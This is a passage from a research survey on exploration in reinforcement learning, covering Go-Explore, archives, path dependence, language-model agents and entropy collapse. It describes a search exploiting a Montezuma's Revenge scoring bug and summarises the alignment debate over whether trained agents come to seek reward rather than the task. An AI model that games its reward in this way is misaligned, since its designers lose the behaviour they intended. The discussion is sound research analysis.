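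Both sides have a point. Loading states is a legitimate way to solve a task for which a good simulator exists, but it is a confounding factor when the aim is to learn why bonus agents fail. An agent that could load states would get past derailment, forgetting and slow learning, so its success can't show which of these problems limited the bonus agents.

Part of the speedup comes from skipping travel time. If a frontier is 200 steps from the start and the agent explores for 100 steps, playing the whole way takes 300 steps, while loading a saved state leaves only the 100 steps of exploration. That threefold speedup is far too small to explain why one algorithm succeeds and another finds nothing. The much larger benefit comes from reliable return. In a chain of 15 steps where one action in ten is right at each step, an agent that can always get back to its furthest point needs about ten attempts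 per step, or 150 in total, instead of 10^15. A policy that reliably reached the frontier would provide the same benefit, but the agent would have to learn it first.

Majercik, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games*, show how much that learning can slow a search when time is short. Their tool looks for a way through an obstacle course while a designer is still editing it. The simulator runs over 800,000 game steps per second, and each search stops after 90 seconds. On 56 searches from real design sessions, Go-Explore with saved states was much faster on average than policy-based Go-Explore or Gallouédec and Dellandréa's variant. Those two had to train a network for each new course, and the searches were too short for the training to save more time than it took. Policy-based Go-Explore also spent more and more time travelling to its frontier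 as the frontier moved away from the start.

The group combined saved states with a policy trained beforehand on computer-generated courses. They used the policy the first time the search explored from a new or improved cell, then switched to random actions. This reduced the average time of the slowest third of searches by more than 15 seconds, although the policy rarely solved a course on its own.

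Policy-based Go-Explore, which returns to earlier states by playing under sticky actions, scored well without resets or a deterministic game. Resets may still matter, because with similar hand-chosen features, the version that loads saved states scored about 18 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as high on Pitfall. But the two versions also differed in other ways, including training budget, and on Montezuma's Revenge the policy-based version's episodes ended at the first lost life, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of resets.

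The experiment also doesn't show how much the choice of cells matters, because Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based version only with chosen features. Guo and colleagues provide a better control. Their agent, DTSIL, also returns to earlier states by playing, and on both games it far outscored a count-bonus agent that had the same information about its position. Neither agent could load saved states, so resets and good features don't explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because each agent had only three runs, but this is the best evidence from Atari that remembering states and returning to them help in their own right.

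### Learned cells

Hand-chosen features raised Go-Explore's score on Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold, so critics can fairly ask how much of the exploration the programmers did in advance. That objection would be much weaker if an agent could learn a good description of its surroundings for itself.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa's Latent Go-Explore replaces cells with a learned summary of each observation. The researchers tried several ways to train it, including the action-guessing task that Never Give Up uses. The algorithm then estimates how crowded the region around each stored summary is and ranks the states from most isolated to most crowded. It picks the state with rank R as its target with probability

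p(1 − p)^(R − 1).

With p = 0.01, the most isolated state has a 1% chance of being selected, and the hundredth most isolated has about a 0.4% chance. The agent travels to the selected state through a series of intermediate targets, skipping any that are too similar to the one before.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa compared Latent Go-Explore with policy-based Go-Explore using simple cells and no task reward. In the continuous maze, both algorithms explored far more than agents with curiosity bonuses, which did no better than random movement. Latent Go-Explore covered almost the whole maze within 100,000 steps, significantly more than Go-Explore. It did so even though the researchers measured exploration in grid cells, which only Go-Explore explicitly tries to collect.

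The difference was larger in a task with a simulated arm and an object. Go-Explore, with a plain grid of positions as its cells, explored only slightly more than random movement and never learned to grasp. Latent Go-Explore clearly did better. The researchers think Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded with their arm mainly because they designed its cells so carefully. Those cells did record grasping explicitly, but Ecoffet's team also loaded saved states, which the version of Go-Explore in this comparison could not do. The two arm experiments therefore can't show whether the cells or the saved states mattered more.

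On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, Latent Go-Explore discovered slightly more cells than policy-based Go-Explore with shrunken frames, in three runs each. Both methods found far fewer cells than the roughly 5,000 that Gallouédec and Dellandréa cite for Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge when it used saved states and chosen features. They conclude that those two advantages are critical in these games, but they removed both at once and so did not measure the effect of each separately.

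Latent Go-Explore also avoids a problem with always following the best known route. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the character can reach the bottom of a ladder by a quick but fatal jump or by a longer, safe route using another ladder. A rule that prefers shorter routes can replace the safe route with the fatal one, and the agent may then never reach the key.

In *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023), Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling argue that the archive itself can cause detachment. When two different situations share a cell, Go-Explore keeps one and discards the other, so it can't return to the discarded one to explore further. They suspect this is why only 57 of 100 runs in an earlier Go-Explore experiment reached the second level of Montezuma's Revenge, but they did not test this.

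Their version never overwrites an entry. It trains a network to predict how many steps separate two screens, up to a limit of 20 or 25. A new state enters the archive only if its predicted distance from every existing entry exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 13 steps and the new state's predicted distances from four existing entries are 8, 15, 12 and 19, the algorithm rejects it because the first and third entries are too close. Direction matters too, since an agent can jump down a cliff much faster than it can climb back up.

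This produced much smaller archives. By the time the agent reached 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the usual archive held 2,839 entries on average, while the new one held 566, or 248 with a stricter threshold. The scores were less impressive. Both algorithms in the table load saved states, and the scores are averages over 20 runs.

| Algorithm | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Frostbite |
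|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, shrunken frames | 1 million | 2,303 | 2,130 | 11,721 |
| Time-Myopic Go-Explore | 1 million | 695 | 2,533 | 3,543 |
| Time-Myopic Go-Explore | 5 million | 2,090 | 3,161 | 4,476 |

The learned version did better only on Gravitar. If overwriting were the main obstacle in these games, an archive that never overwrites should have done better, but the test was too short to rule out overwriting as the main obstacle. Go-Explore's exploration phase usually runs for 2 billion frames, and a discarded state may matter only much later. The learned version also had to train its network from scratch, and Höftmann and colleagues changed how long the agent repeats its random actions, so the archive was not the only difference. Longer runs would take a lot of computation because the algorithm compares every new state with the whole archive.

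Theory gives some support for using imperfect cells. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when PC-PG groups similar states together, mistakes in the grouping matter only in states a good policy would visit. But their bound multiplies the average error over those states by 2/(1 − γ)³, which is 2 million when γ = 0.99. The guarantee becomes meaningless once that error exceeds about 0.00005, so it can't explain why Go-Explore works with cells as crude as shrunken screens.

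### Agent57's success without an archive

Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games without ever returning to an archived state. This suggests that either detachment and derailment are less damaging than Ecoffet and colleagues believe, or an archive is not the only way to overcome them.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore, using downscaled frames, with Agent57 on the eleven games for which they had trained policies. Go-Explore scored higher on seven, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it averaged 43,791 points to Agent57's 9,352. Agent57 scored higher on Pitfall (18,756 to 6,954), Venture, Gravitar and Solaris, with more than double Go-Explore's score on the last two.

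Agent57 had an easier test, without sticky actions, and trained for about three times as many frames, but Go-Explore could load saved states. These differences make the scores hard to compare, but they don't change the fact that an agent can explore Pitfall well without an archive.

That is evidence that agents can do without an archive, though detachment may still be a problem. Agent57's episodic bonus keeps rewarding the route to a frontier, and some of its policies explore much less than others, so it may reduce both detachment and derailment without an archive. Its low score on Montezuma's Revenge fits the weakness its designers had already found in Never Give Up, which didn't learn to vary its use of keys from one episode to the next.

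Go-Explore's scores on Pitfall suggest that its archive was limited there by how well the cells distinguished the places that matter. When Go-Explore defined cells by chosen features instead of shrunken frames, its score rose from well below Agent57's to more than five times Agent57's.

### The missing comparisons

No experiment has yet separated all these influences on the two games at the centre of the debate. One missing experiment would have a PPO agent with a count bonus start its episodes from saved states chosen at random from its own past. If it scored nearly as well as Go-Explore, resets would account for most of the gain. If it still got stuck, Go-Explore's way of choosing where to return would explain the gain. The robot-arm task would be a good place to start, since the cells and the bonus agent already exist.

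Policy-based Go-Explore also needs a full test with cells based on shrunken frames. Ecoffet and colleagues tested saved states with cells based on either shrunken frames or chosen features, but they tested the policy only with chosen features. Gallouédec and Dellandréa ran part of this test, but they used a different learning algorithm and counted cells instead of measuring game scores.

To measure derailment, researchers could vary the randomness during the agent's return to a saved state while keeping the archive and the exploration after arrival unchanged. Yang and colleagues did this only in small grid worlds. To measure detachment, researchers could delete old archive entries at different rates. If a policy-based agent did just as well when old entries were deleted quickly, forgetting distant frontiers could not be what limits other agents. Giving Agent57 the same chosen features and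 sticky actions as Go-Explore would show how much of the remaining difference on Montezuma's Revenge comes from those features.

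## How far early discoveries fix the final strategy

Saying that an agent's early discovery led to an inferior final strategy can mean three things. The discovery may only delay the best strategy, so that longer training would still reach it. It may determine which strategy the agent keeps, however long training lasts. Or it may shape what the agent aims at, meaning what it would pursue in a new situation where its old habits and the reward favor different actions.

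| Claim about early finds | How to recognise it | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| They delay the best strategy | Differences between runs disappear with more training | The plain softmax gradient on a bandit; the flat stretches of ray interference |
| They decide which strategy the agent keeps | Differences remain however long training lasts | The sampled natural gradient, which can commit to a wrong action for good |
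| They shape what the agent aims at | Differences appear in new situations where habit and reward conflict | None of the game experiments so far |

Most results from games are hard to place in this table because the runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so a long delay can't be distinguished from a permanent commitment. In the two-sided combination lock, for example, RND agents often learned one chain and neglected the other, but they might have explored the second chain if the runs had continued.

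### Routes with a shared history

Go-Explore's archive makes a search less dependent on its early finds, because a high score in one cell leaves the entries for other cells intact. When the 2019 version finds a better route to a cell, it also resets its count of how often it has selected that cell. This makes the cell more likely to be selected again, since the new state may be a better starting point than the old one.

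Every new route extends a stored one, including any detours in it. Suppose a search first reaches a doorway by a detour of 60 actions and then discovers ten rooms beyond it. If it later reaches the doorway in 30 actions, the shorter route replaces the old one at the doorway, but the routes to the ten rooms still begin with the detour. Ecoffet and colleagues do not splice in the better beginning, because the rest of an old route may fail when it starts from a slightly different state in the same cell. The route to each room keeps the detour until further exploration happens to reach that room by way of the shorter route.

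By 2021 the group had noticed that high-scoring routes within a single Atari run tended to share most of their actions. The robot arm's routes were more varied. Some threw the object onto the shelf and others put it down gently. To pick ten varied demonstrations from one robot-arm run, Ecoffet and colleagues began with the shortest successful route, then repeatedly added the one that differed most, on average, from those they had already picked. They measured the difference between routes a and b as

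d(a, b) = (1/L) Σ 1[aᵢ ≠ bᵢ],

where L is the length of the shorter route and the sum counts the steps at which the actions differ. The arm's actions are continuous, so two independent choices almost never match exactly, and identical actions mean that the routes share a history. If a route of 100 actions copies the first 80 from another and then branches off, d is 0.2. On Atari, ten routes from one run would have repeated most of the same decisions, which is why the group ran the whole search ten times.

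Separate runs can reach very different results. In the 2019 experiment with shrunken frames, 57 of 100 searches completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 1.2 billion frames. All 100 used the same settings, so chance decided which ones succeeded. The other 43 may not have been stuck, since the successful searches needed 640 million frames on average and the number of cells was still rising steadily when the experiment ended. With cells based on chosen features, all 50 searches completed at least seven levels in half as many frames. The difference on level 1 therefore looks more like a delay than a permanent commitment.

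Pitfall is a clearer example of a search getting stuck. With chosen features, the 2019 searches visited all 255 rooms, but their best routes levelled off at an average of 70,264 points out of a possible 112,000. The group describes this as a local optimum because the search could not find a higher-scoring route by starting from any of those in the archive, which stored only one route to each place.

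The group does not say which routes were missing. One possible explanation is the time limit. A game of Pitfall lasts 20 minutes, and the archive keeps the higher-scoring route even if it has used more time. A route that arrives with 20,000 points and two minutes left would replace one with 18,000 points and ten minutes left, although the second has a better chance of a high final score. Whatever the cause, the limitation was not permanent, since the policies that the group trained for its 2021 paper averaged 102,571 points.

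### The treasure-room bug

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each until the game moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that triggers a bug, keeping the player in the room while new gems continue to appear. In 51 of the 57 searches that completed the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited the bug.

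This strategy may not have been inferior if only score counts. The 2019 study's best agent scored 18,003,200 points over 1,441 levels in about 6.2 million frames, or 1,000 points every 344 frames (roughly six seconds). If gems reappear faster than that, staying in the room earns points faster than finishing levels. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes because the bug inflated the scores.

The bug may still have held the search back. A player caught in it can never reach the next level but keeps gaining points. If a trapped state and a normal one look the same when shrunk, they share a cell, and the archive keeps whichever has the higher score. The search could therefore lose states from which it could have reached the next level. This may be partly why only one of the 100 searches completed the second level, though the group did not test this. The searches with chosen features, which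 favoured the highest level reached, spent less time on the bug, and none of their highest-scoring routes used it.

The archive also made the problem easy to fix. The group discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive, because a route that has moved on to level 2 can't have triggered the bug on level 1. All 57 searches still contained a usable route. If a single network had learned to stay in the treasure room, there would have been no stored alternative. But someone had to notice the bug and decide that those points should not count, because an archive ranked by score can contain a better strategy without ever ranking it first.

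### One demonstration or ten

Go-Explore's robustification phase tests how much a final policy depends on the demonstrations it learns from. Training on a single demonstration that completed level 1 succeeded in only 40% of attempts. Training succeeded with all five sets of ten demonstrations, with each demonstration taken from a different successful search.

This looks like a benefit of varied histories, but a simpler explanation also fits. With ten demonstrations, the agent has to match only one of them for the attempt to count as a success. If each demonstration had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

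1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 0.994,

and all five groups would succeed about 97% of the time. Ten chances instead of one could therefore account for the result, even if the agent learned nothing by combining routes. The calculation is only rough, because the ten demonstrations shared one network and one training budget. The group also changed other settings, including the success rate at which the starting point moves back, which it lowered from 20% to 10%. Training on ten routes from the same search would help show whether separate histories matter, but the group reports no such test on Atari.

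A demonstration's content can matter more than its score. The human recording that Salimans and Chen used scored 71,500 points but did not complete level 3, and their agent reached 74,500. The demonstrations that Go-Explore produced with chosen features in 2019 scored only 35,200 to 51,900, but all of them completed level 3. Policies trained on them averaged 666,474 points and completed about 50 levels. Every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so an agent that can finish level 3 can keep going. The two studies differed in other ways, including the number of demonstrations, but the Go-Explore group considers the demonstrations' completion of level 3 the main reason for the gap.

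An early route can therefore limit an agent severely if it stops just short of a skill that opens up the rest of the game. But an agent can still learn to score higher than the route it started from. On Pitfall, the 2019 policies averaged 59,494 points, while their best demonstration scored 45,643. The group thinks this gain is too large to come from small improvements along the same routes.

### When a lucky shortcut replaces a reliable route

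Later discoveries can also lock in a bad strategy. In the example of the robot and the busy highway, a lucky crossing replaces the reliable route over the overpass, even if the search found the overpass first. Suppose the crossing takes eight steps and the robot has a 50% chance of surviving each. Starting from the roadside, it gets across about once in 256 attempts. A search that saves its progress after every step needs only about two tries per step, or 16 in total. Every route it then finds to places on the far side includes the lucky crossing.

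Taking the best route from ten separate searches would not help, because every search would end up with the same kind of shortcut. Across their two papers, Ecoffet and colleagues propose other fixes:

- Train on many of the routes from each search, or even all of them, including those that the archive later replaced. If the highway routes fail in training, the agent can fall back on the overpass. The 2019 paper warns that this could be less efficient than learning from scratch if too much of the stored experience depends on luck.
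- Make the agent play its way back to each cell, as policy-based Go-Explore does, so that it meets different traffic every time.
- Record how often the policy succeeds in reaching each cell, and replace a reliable route only when the policy can follow the new one reliably too. If rewards vary by chance, the program can track their average in the same way.
- Keep loading saved states, but repeat the search with different random seeds to estimate which routes are reliable. Routes that pass through the same cells in the same order would count as one route.

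The last proposal could make an unreliable route look reliable. A straight crossing might pass through the same cells in every search, even though each search needed different timing to survive it. The program would have to measure how often an agent can follow the route in new traffic, rather than count how many searches found it.

Policy-based Go-Explore shows that the second fix can work in two games, but neither game contains a highway of this kind. It omits the reliability checks because they were unnecessary in these games, so how well the checks would work is unknown.

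### Regions the search surrounds but does not enter

An archive can also hinder the search simply by growing, because each cell added elsewhere makes the search less likely to return to a useful one. Suppose every cell has the same weight, and five cells are close enough to a doorway for random actions to get through it. In an archive of 1,000 cells, the search selects one of those five once in 200 selections on average. In an archive of 50,000, it does so once in 10,000.

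Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, turns this into a theorem about dilution. If the highest and lowest weights of cells stay within a fixed ratio of each other, the chance of entering a particular unentered region in the next episode is at most

C / |A|,

where |A| is the number of cells in the archive and C is a constant that depends on the length of an episode and the ratio of the weights. The theorem covers the 2019 version of Go-Explore, which adds 1 to each cell's weight and so keeps the ratio bounded. The basic weight in the 2021 version has no such minimum, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. There, a rarely visited cell beside a doorway keeps a larger share of the selections, but one that the search has visited often fades like any other.

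TopoExplore adds one term to the weights Go-Explore uses to select cells. It uses persistent homology, a mathematical method for detecting holes in a set of points, to find regions that the archive surrounds but has not entered. The cells around such a region share a bonus that grows with the region's size and the number of cells in the archive, so they are not selected less often as the search discovers more elsewhere. Most of these cells will face a solid wall, but the program can't detect which ones. It therefore lowers a cell's share of the bonus each time the cell is selected, and removes it after eight selections. Once every surrounding cell has lost its share, the program treats the region as sealed and stops giving the bonus.

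Carlson compared the two methods on 189 small grid worlds from a benchmark built for the purpose, with a million steps in each. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 worlds and Go-Explore in 152. TopoExplore found 16 goals that Go-Explore missed and missed one that Go-Explore found. Where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000.

The gap was larger in an open field with six or eight separate chambers, a layout that closely fits the theory's assumptions. TopoExplore entered every chamber in all five runs at each size, while Go-Explore did so in only one or two. But in a spiral with eight chambers, neither method entered them all in any of 30 runs, because the main difficulty was reaching the chambers. With an added bonus for doorways and other bottlenecks, TopoExplore entered all eight in 28 of 30 runs.

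These are differences in speed. Carlson also proves that both methods eventually visit every reachable cell of a finite grid, so dilution is evidence that early exploration can delay a discovery, but not that it can prevent one. But the delay can be severe. With a fixed budget and enough explored territory elsewhere, Go-Explore's chance of entering all the remaining chambers shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

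On Montezuma's Revenge, the extra term did not improve the final outcome. Over 50 pairs of searches, the median score was 27,500 with the term and 30,000 without it, a difference well within chance. The search reached the last of the level's 24 rooms in 60% of runs with the term and 62% without. This is probably because the archive seldom surrounds a room before the search enters it. In a separate set of 100 runs in which the program checked for enclosed rooms, this happened in only seven. The enclosed room was the same in six of those seven runs, and in five of those six the search entered it 186,000 to 853,000 frames sooner than the paired run without the term.

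The same 50 pairs provide some evidence on path dependence. After a million frames, the searches with the extra term were ahead by a median of two rooms. They had reached their fifth room after 0.69 million frames, compared with 0.99 million for the others. By two million frames the lead had faded, so the head start had no visible effect on where these searches ended up. This result may not carry over to agents without an archive, which makes catching up easier because a search that falls behind keeps its earlier progress.

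### From early rewards to goals

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, go further. They suggest that early rewards can shape an agent's goals, which then affect what it explores.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, a well-known source for this idea, argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, and that the agent need not come to value the reward itself. An agent trained to put away trash might come to pursue clean rooms instead. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to reliably take the reward and leave the pizza. In 2023 Turner added that the argument concerns policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of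 their environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

Exploration matters because training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Suppose an agent trained to collect trash could also press a button that gives it reward directly. It won't learn to press the button if it never tries it. A sufficiently capable agent might avoid the button because it foresees that pressing it would change its aims.

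Critics reply that incomplete exploration is unlikely to preserve an agent's original aim of completing the task. Whenever completing the task and maximising reward require different actions during training, a policy that picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more than one that only completes the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. On this view, an agent would keep aiming at the task only if the reward matched the task almost perfectly in practice.

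Defenders of the idea answer that the order of events matters. If the reward and the task coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to aim at either or both, and it is hard to predict which. By the time the two differ, the agent may be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change it. Defenders add that no agent can explore everything, because some actions would destroy it. Another objection is that reinforcement-learning algorithms vary too much to support a general conclusion. For instance, an algorithm that estimates values from stored experience can learn from actions that its current policy would no longer choose.

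The evidence from bandits and games supports the first step of Turner's argument. Policy-gradient agents barely learn from actions they almost never take, and the MysteryPath agents on their safe tiles never learned the goal's value. But this evidence shows how agents behave in their training environment, not what they aim at. An agent that aims at gems, one that aims at points and one that aims at leaving each room could all play Montezuma's Revenge in much the same way.

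Go-Explore's search kept the highest-scoring routes, including those that used the treasure-room bug, because its programmers wrote that rule. The search had no network and no aims of its own, so it wasn't choosing reward over the task. The policies then trained on routes without the bug, so their behavior doesn't show what an agent would have learned from the original routes. Policies that learned from three levels went on to complete dozens, which shows that a skill can carry over to new levels. But the new levels were almost identical to the third, so the result is consistent with several different aims.

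Agents trained with a novelty bonus come a little closer to testing whether an agent has acquired an aim or only a habit. Ecoffet and colleagues observed that such agents often wander into dead ends or jump for no apparent reason. Jumping takes them to positions they can't reach on foot, and the bonus was part of what they were trained to maximise, so they may simply have been doing what it rewarded. An agent that kept jumping long after researchers had removed the bonus and trained it on score alone would be stronger evidence of an aim, though even that could be a leftover habit. If the agent also found other ways to reach high places in rooms it had never seen, that would indicate that it was aiming to reach them.

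### Forking a single run

Separate runs differ in many chance events, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one early discovery. A better experiment would copy a single run partway through and vary only what each copy discovers next.

The opening room of Montezuma's Revenge would suit this experiment because it has one key and two doors. Researchers could train an agent until it reliably fetches the key, then save its network, the state of its learning algorithm and any archive. They would give one group of copies a successful route through the left door, another group a route through the right door, and a third group no route. The two routes should match in length and score, and the copies should train on them equally often. All the copies would then continue training under the same settings.

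Each group would need many copies with different random seeds, because small differences grow. In one of Carlson's pairs on Montezuma's Revenge, the two runs started from the same seed but diverged before they reached the room of interest. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other ended with a particular strategy, about 24 copies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the split were 60% and 40%, each group would need about 97 copies.

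If the gap between the groups shrank as training continued, the early discovery would only have caused a delay. If the gap remained long after scores had stopped improving, the discovery would have determined which strategy the agents kept, at least for any practical length of training. Running the experiment with and without an archive would show how much path dependence an archive removes. Storing several routes per cell would show how much of the remaining path dependence comes from overwriting.

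To test for aims as well, researchers could use the treasure room, where a player caught in the bug gains points without finishing the level. They could train one group of copies on routes that exploit the bug and another on routes that leave the room normally, then repair the bug and continue training both on the ordinary game until they played equally well. They would then stop all learning and place the agents in new rooms where they had to choose between more gems and an open exit. The gems and the exit would have to change position between tests so that a memorised movement could not be mistaken for an aim. If the two groups still made consistently different choices, that would be evidence that their early discoveries had shaped their aims as well as their routes.

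## Whether the same failures occur in language models

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can serve as an agent if a program gives it a description of the situation and carries out the action it writes. Unlike an agent that learns Montezuma's Revenge from scratch, it starts with the information that keys open doors, because its training text often mentions keys and doors.

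Because of this knowledge, a language model can skip much of the blind search at which the Atari agents failed. But premature convergence still occurs when developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. Derailment mostly disappears in text-only tasks but returns when the model works in live software.

### What human players know before they start

Research on human players shows how much prior knowledge can matter. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. Players had to fetch the key and reach the door, but nobody told them this. The researchers then changed the graphics without changing the layout or the solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

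| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original graphics | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, hiding where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden, along with those for platforms and ladders | 20 minutes | 40 |

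In the last version, players moved almost at random and visited nine times as many states as in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. General knowledge mattered more than specific facts, since players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were.

The researchers also changed the graphics of a simpler game that a reinforcement-learning agent could finish. People needed about 3,000 actions with the original graphics and 6,500 with the new ones. An agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million in both cases, because it started with no expectations about the graphics. Much of the human advantage in exploration therefore came from prior knowledge, which a language model might supply.

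### Intelligent Go-Explore

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) keeps Go-Explore's loop but uses a language model, GPT-4, instead of fixed rules to choose which archived state to return to, which actions to try there, and which new states are interesting enough to keep. The program returns to a state by restoring it in the simulator, and shows GPT-4 the actions it has already tried from that state.

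One test of Intelligent Go-Explore was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations. GPT-4 using ReAct solved 82% with the same budget. ReAct is a standard method in which the model writes its reasoning before each action, and it has no archive.

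The other tests were BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and three text games from a collection called TextWorld. In one of these games, Coin Collector, the agent has to find a coin in a maze of rooms while seeing only the description of the current room. Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method that found the coin.

The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. The table gives success rates for the Game of 24, the hardest type of BabyAI task, and a TextWorld cooking game.

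| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of archived state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| None of the three choices made by GPT-4 | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

In the two longer tasks, choosing what to try mattered most, but choosing where to return also helped a great deal. The comparison puts the original Go-Explore at a disadvantage, because it normally uses millions or billions of steps and each BabyAI attempt lasted only 250.

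The result without a list of earlier actions is the most informative about premature convergence. In the Game of 24, this version did worse than the one in which GPT-4 made none of the three choices, probably because GPT-4 kept proposing the same plausible operations. Its weights never changed during the test, so strong expectations can apparently keep an agent from trying alternatives even without training on the task.

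A model whose weights stay fixed can't lose a route through catastrophic forgetting, but it can still fail to use what is in its context, the text it receives as input. Reflexion, which adds notes from the previous attempt, did no better than ReAct in the TextWorld games. Lu and colleagues suspect that the record of earlier play had become too long for GPT-4 to use. Filtering the archive keeps the context short. However, Intelligent Go-Explore needs a model call for every decision, which Carlson points out is computationally expensive, so it can require a lot of computation even when it takes few game steps.

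### Learning from past attempts in text games

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) introduces GLoW, a language-model agent that keeps a list of states and full records of its five best attempts. The model reads these records and lists important states, noting the score reached from each and how much more might be possible there. For instance, if several good attempts end at the same obstacle, the model may rate the state before it as promising even though no attempt has yet succeeded from there.

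GLoW then returns to a chosen state by replaying the stored actions and explores from it three times. After each try, the model compares the attempts and notes which actions seem to have helped. In the adventure game Zork I, a troll stops players who arrive without a sword. Picking up the sword earns no points, so the model can't tell from the score alone why it matters, but it can find out by comparing several attempts.

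The tests used ten text games from the Jericho benchmark. The table shows results for six of them, with those for the language-model agents averaged over three runs. XTX combines Go-Explore's idea of returning to earlier states with trained networks, and MC-DML uses a language model to guide a tree search.

| Game | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | MC-DML | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 400,000 | 800,000 |
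| Zork I | 48 | 44 | 73 | 49 | 103 |
| Deephome | 11 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 78 |
| Ludicorp | 20 | 28 | 74 | 20 | 79 |
| Enchanter | 47 | 50 | 62 | 20 | 52 |
| Detective | 113 | 317 | 310 | 347 | 312 |
| Pentari | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

ReAct started every 50-step episode at the beginning of the game, so it could never get more than 50 actions from the start. The other two language-model agents could continue from where an earlier attempt had stopped. That probably explains most of the difference between them and ReAct on Deephome, where Intelligent Go-Explore did almost as well as GLoW. On Zork I and Ludicorp, returning alone raised the score little or not at all, and the improvement came from the analysis of past attempts. When Kim and Hwang removed that analysis and the stored attempts, the Ludicorp score fell from 74 to 22.

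The model may have read walkthroughs of Zork I, a famous game. This could help explain how GLoW scored so much in so few steps, but not why it beat the other agents, which used the same model. The model's knowledge did not always help. On Pentari, all three language-model agents in the table scored exactly 30 in every run, while the tree search reached 70. The three agents may have met the same obstacle and failed to think of a way past it.

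GLoW also involves a tradeoff between depth and breadth. With five tries per state instead of three, it could return to only a few states, and its Zork I score dropped from 73 to 59. The researchers attribute such losses to the agent getting stuck in local optima.

### Entropy collapse

The agents in these games used models with fixed weights. Developers also use reinforcement learning to change the weights, most often to make models better at mathematics and programming. The state is then the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each new token is an action. The reward is typically 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, so it arrives only after hundreds or thousands of actions. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and makes the tokens in answers that score above average more likely.

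Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families this way. In every run without a countermeasure, entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By update 800, both figures were above 90%.

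The researchers found that one formula fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = b − a·exp(H),

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The model then scores 30% at an entropy of 0.69, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, which is its ceiling. By fitting the formula to the first 36 updates, the researchers could predict accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm did not change the curve.

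To explain the collapse, they start from the softmax gradient, in which an action's own probability π(a) scales its update. For a single state and a learning rate η, entropy changes in one update by about

−η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)),

where A(a) is the action's advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely actions also tend to be the better ones. Take two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the likely token earns 1 and the rare one 0, the covariance is about 0.036 and entropy falls. If the rewards are the other way round, it is −0.036 and entropy rises. A pretrained model is usually right about which tokens are good, so most updates make it more certain.

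This is reasonable for problems the model can already solve. It becomes premature convergence when the model stops producing an unusual approach that would have solved other problems. But as in the game experiments, performance that has plateaued after 2,400 updates may still improve much later in training.

### Remedies for entropy collapse

Cui and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus did not solve the problem. Bonus weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, while a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines.

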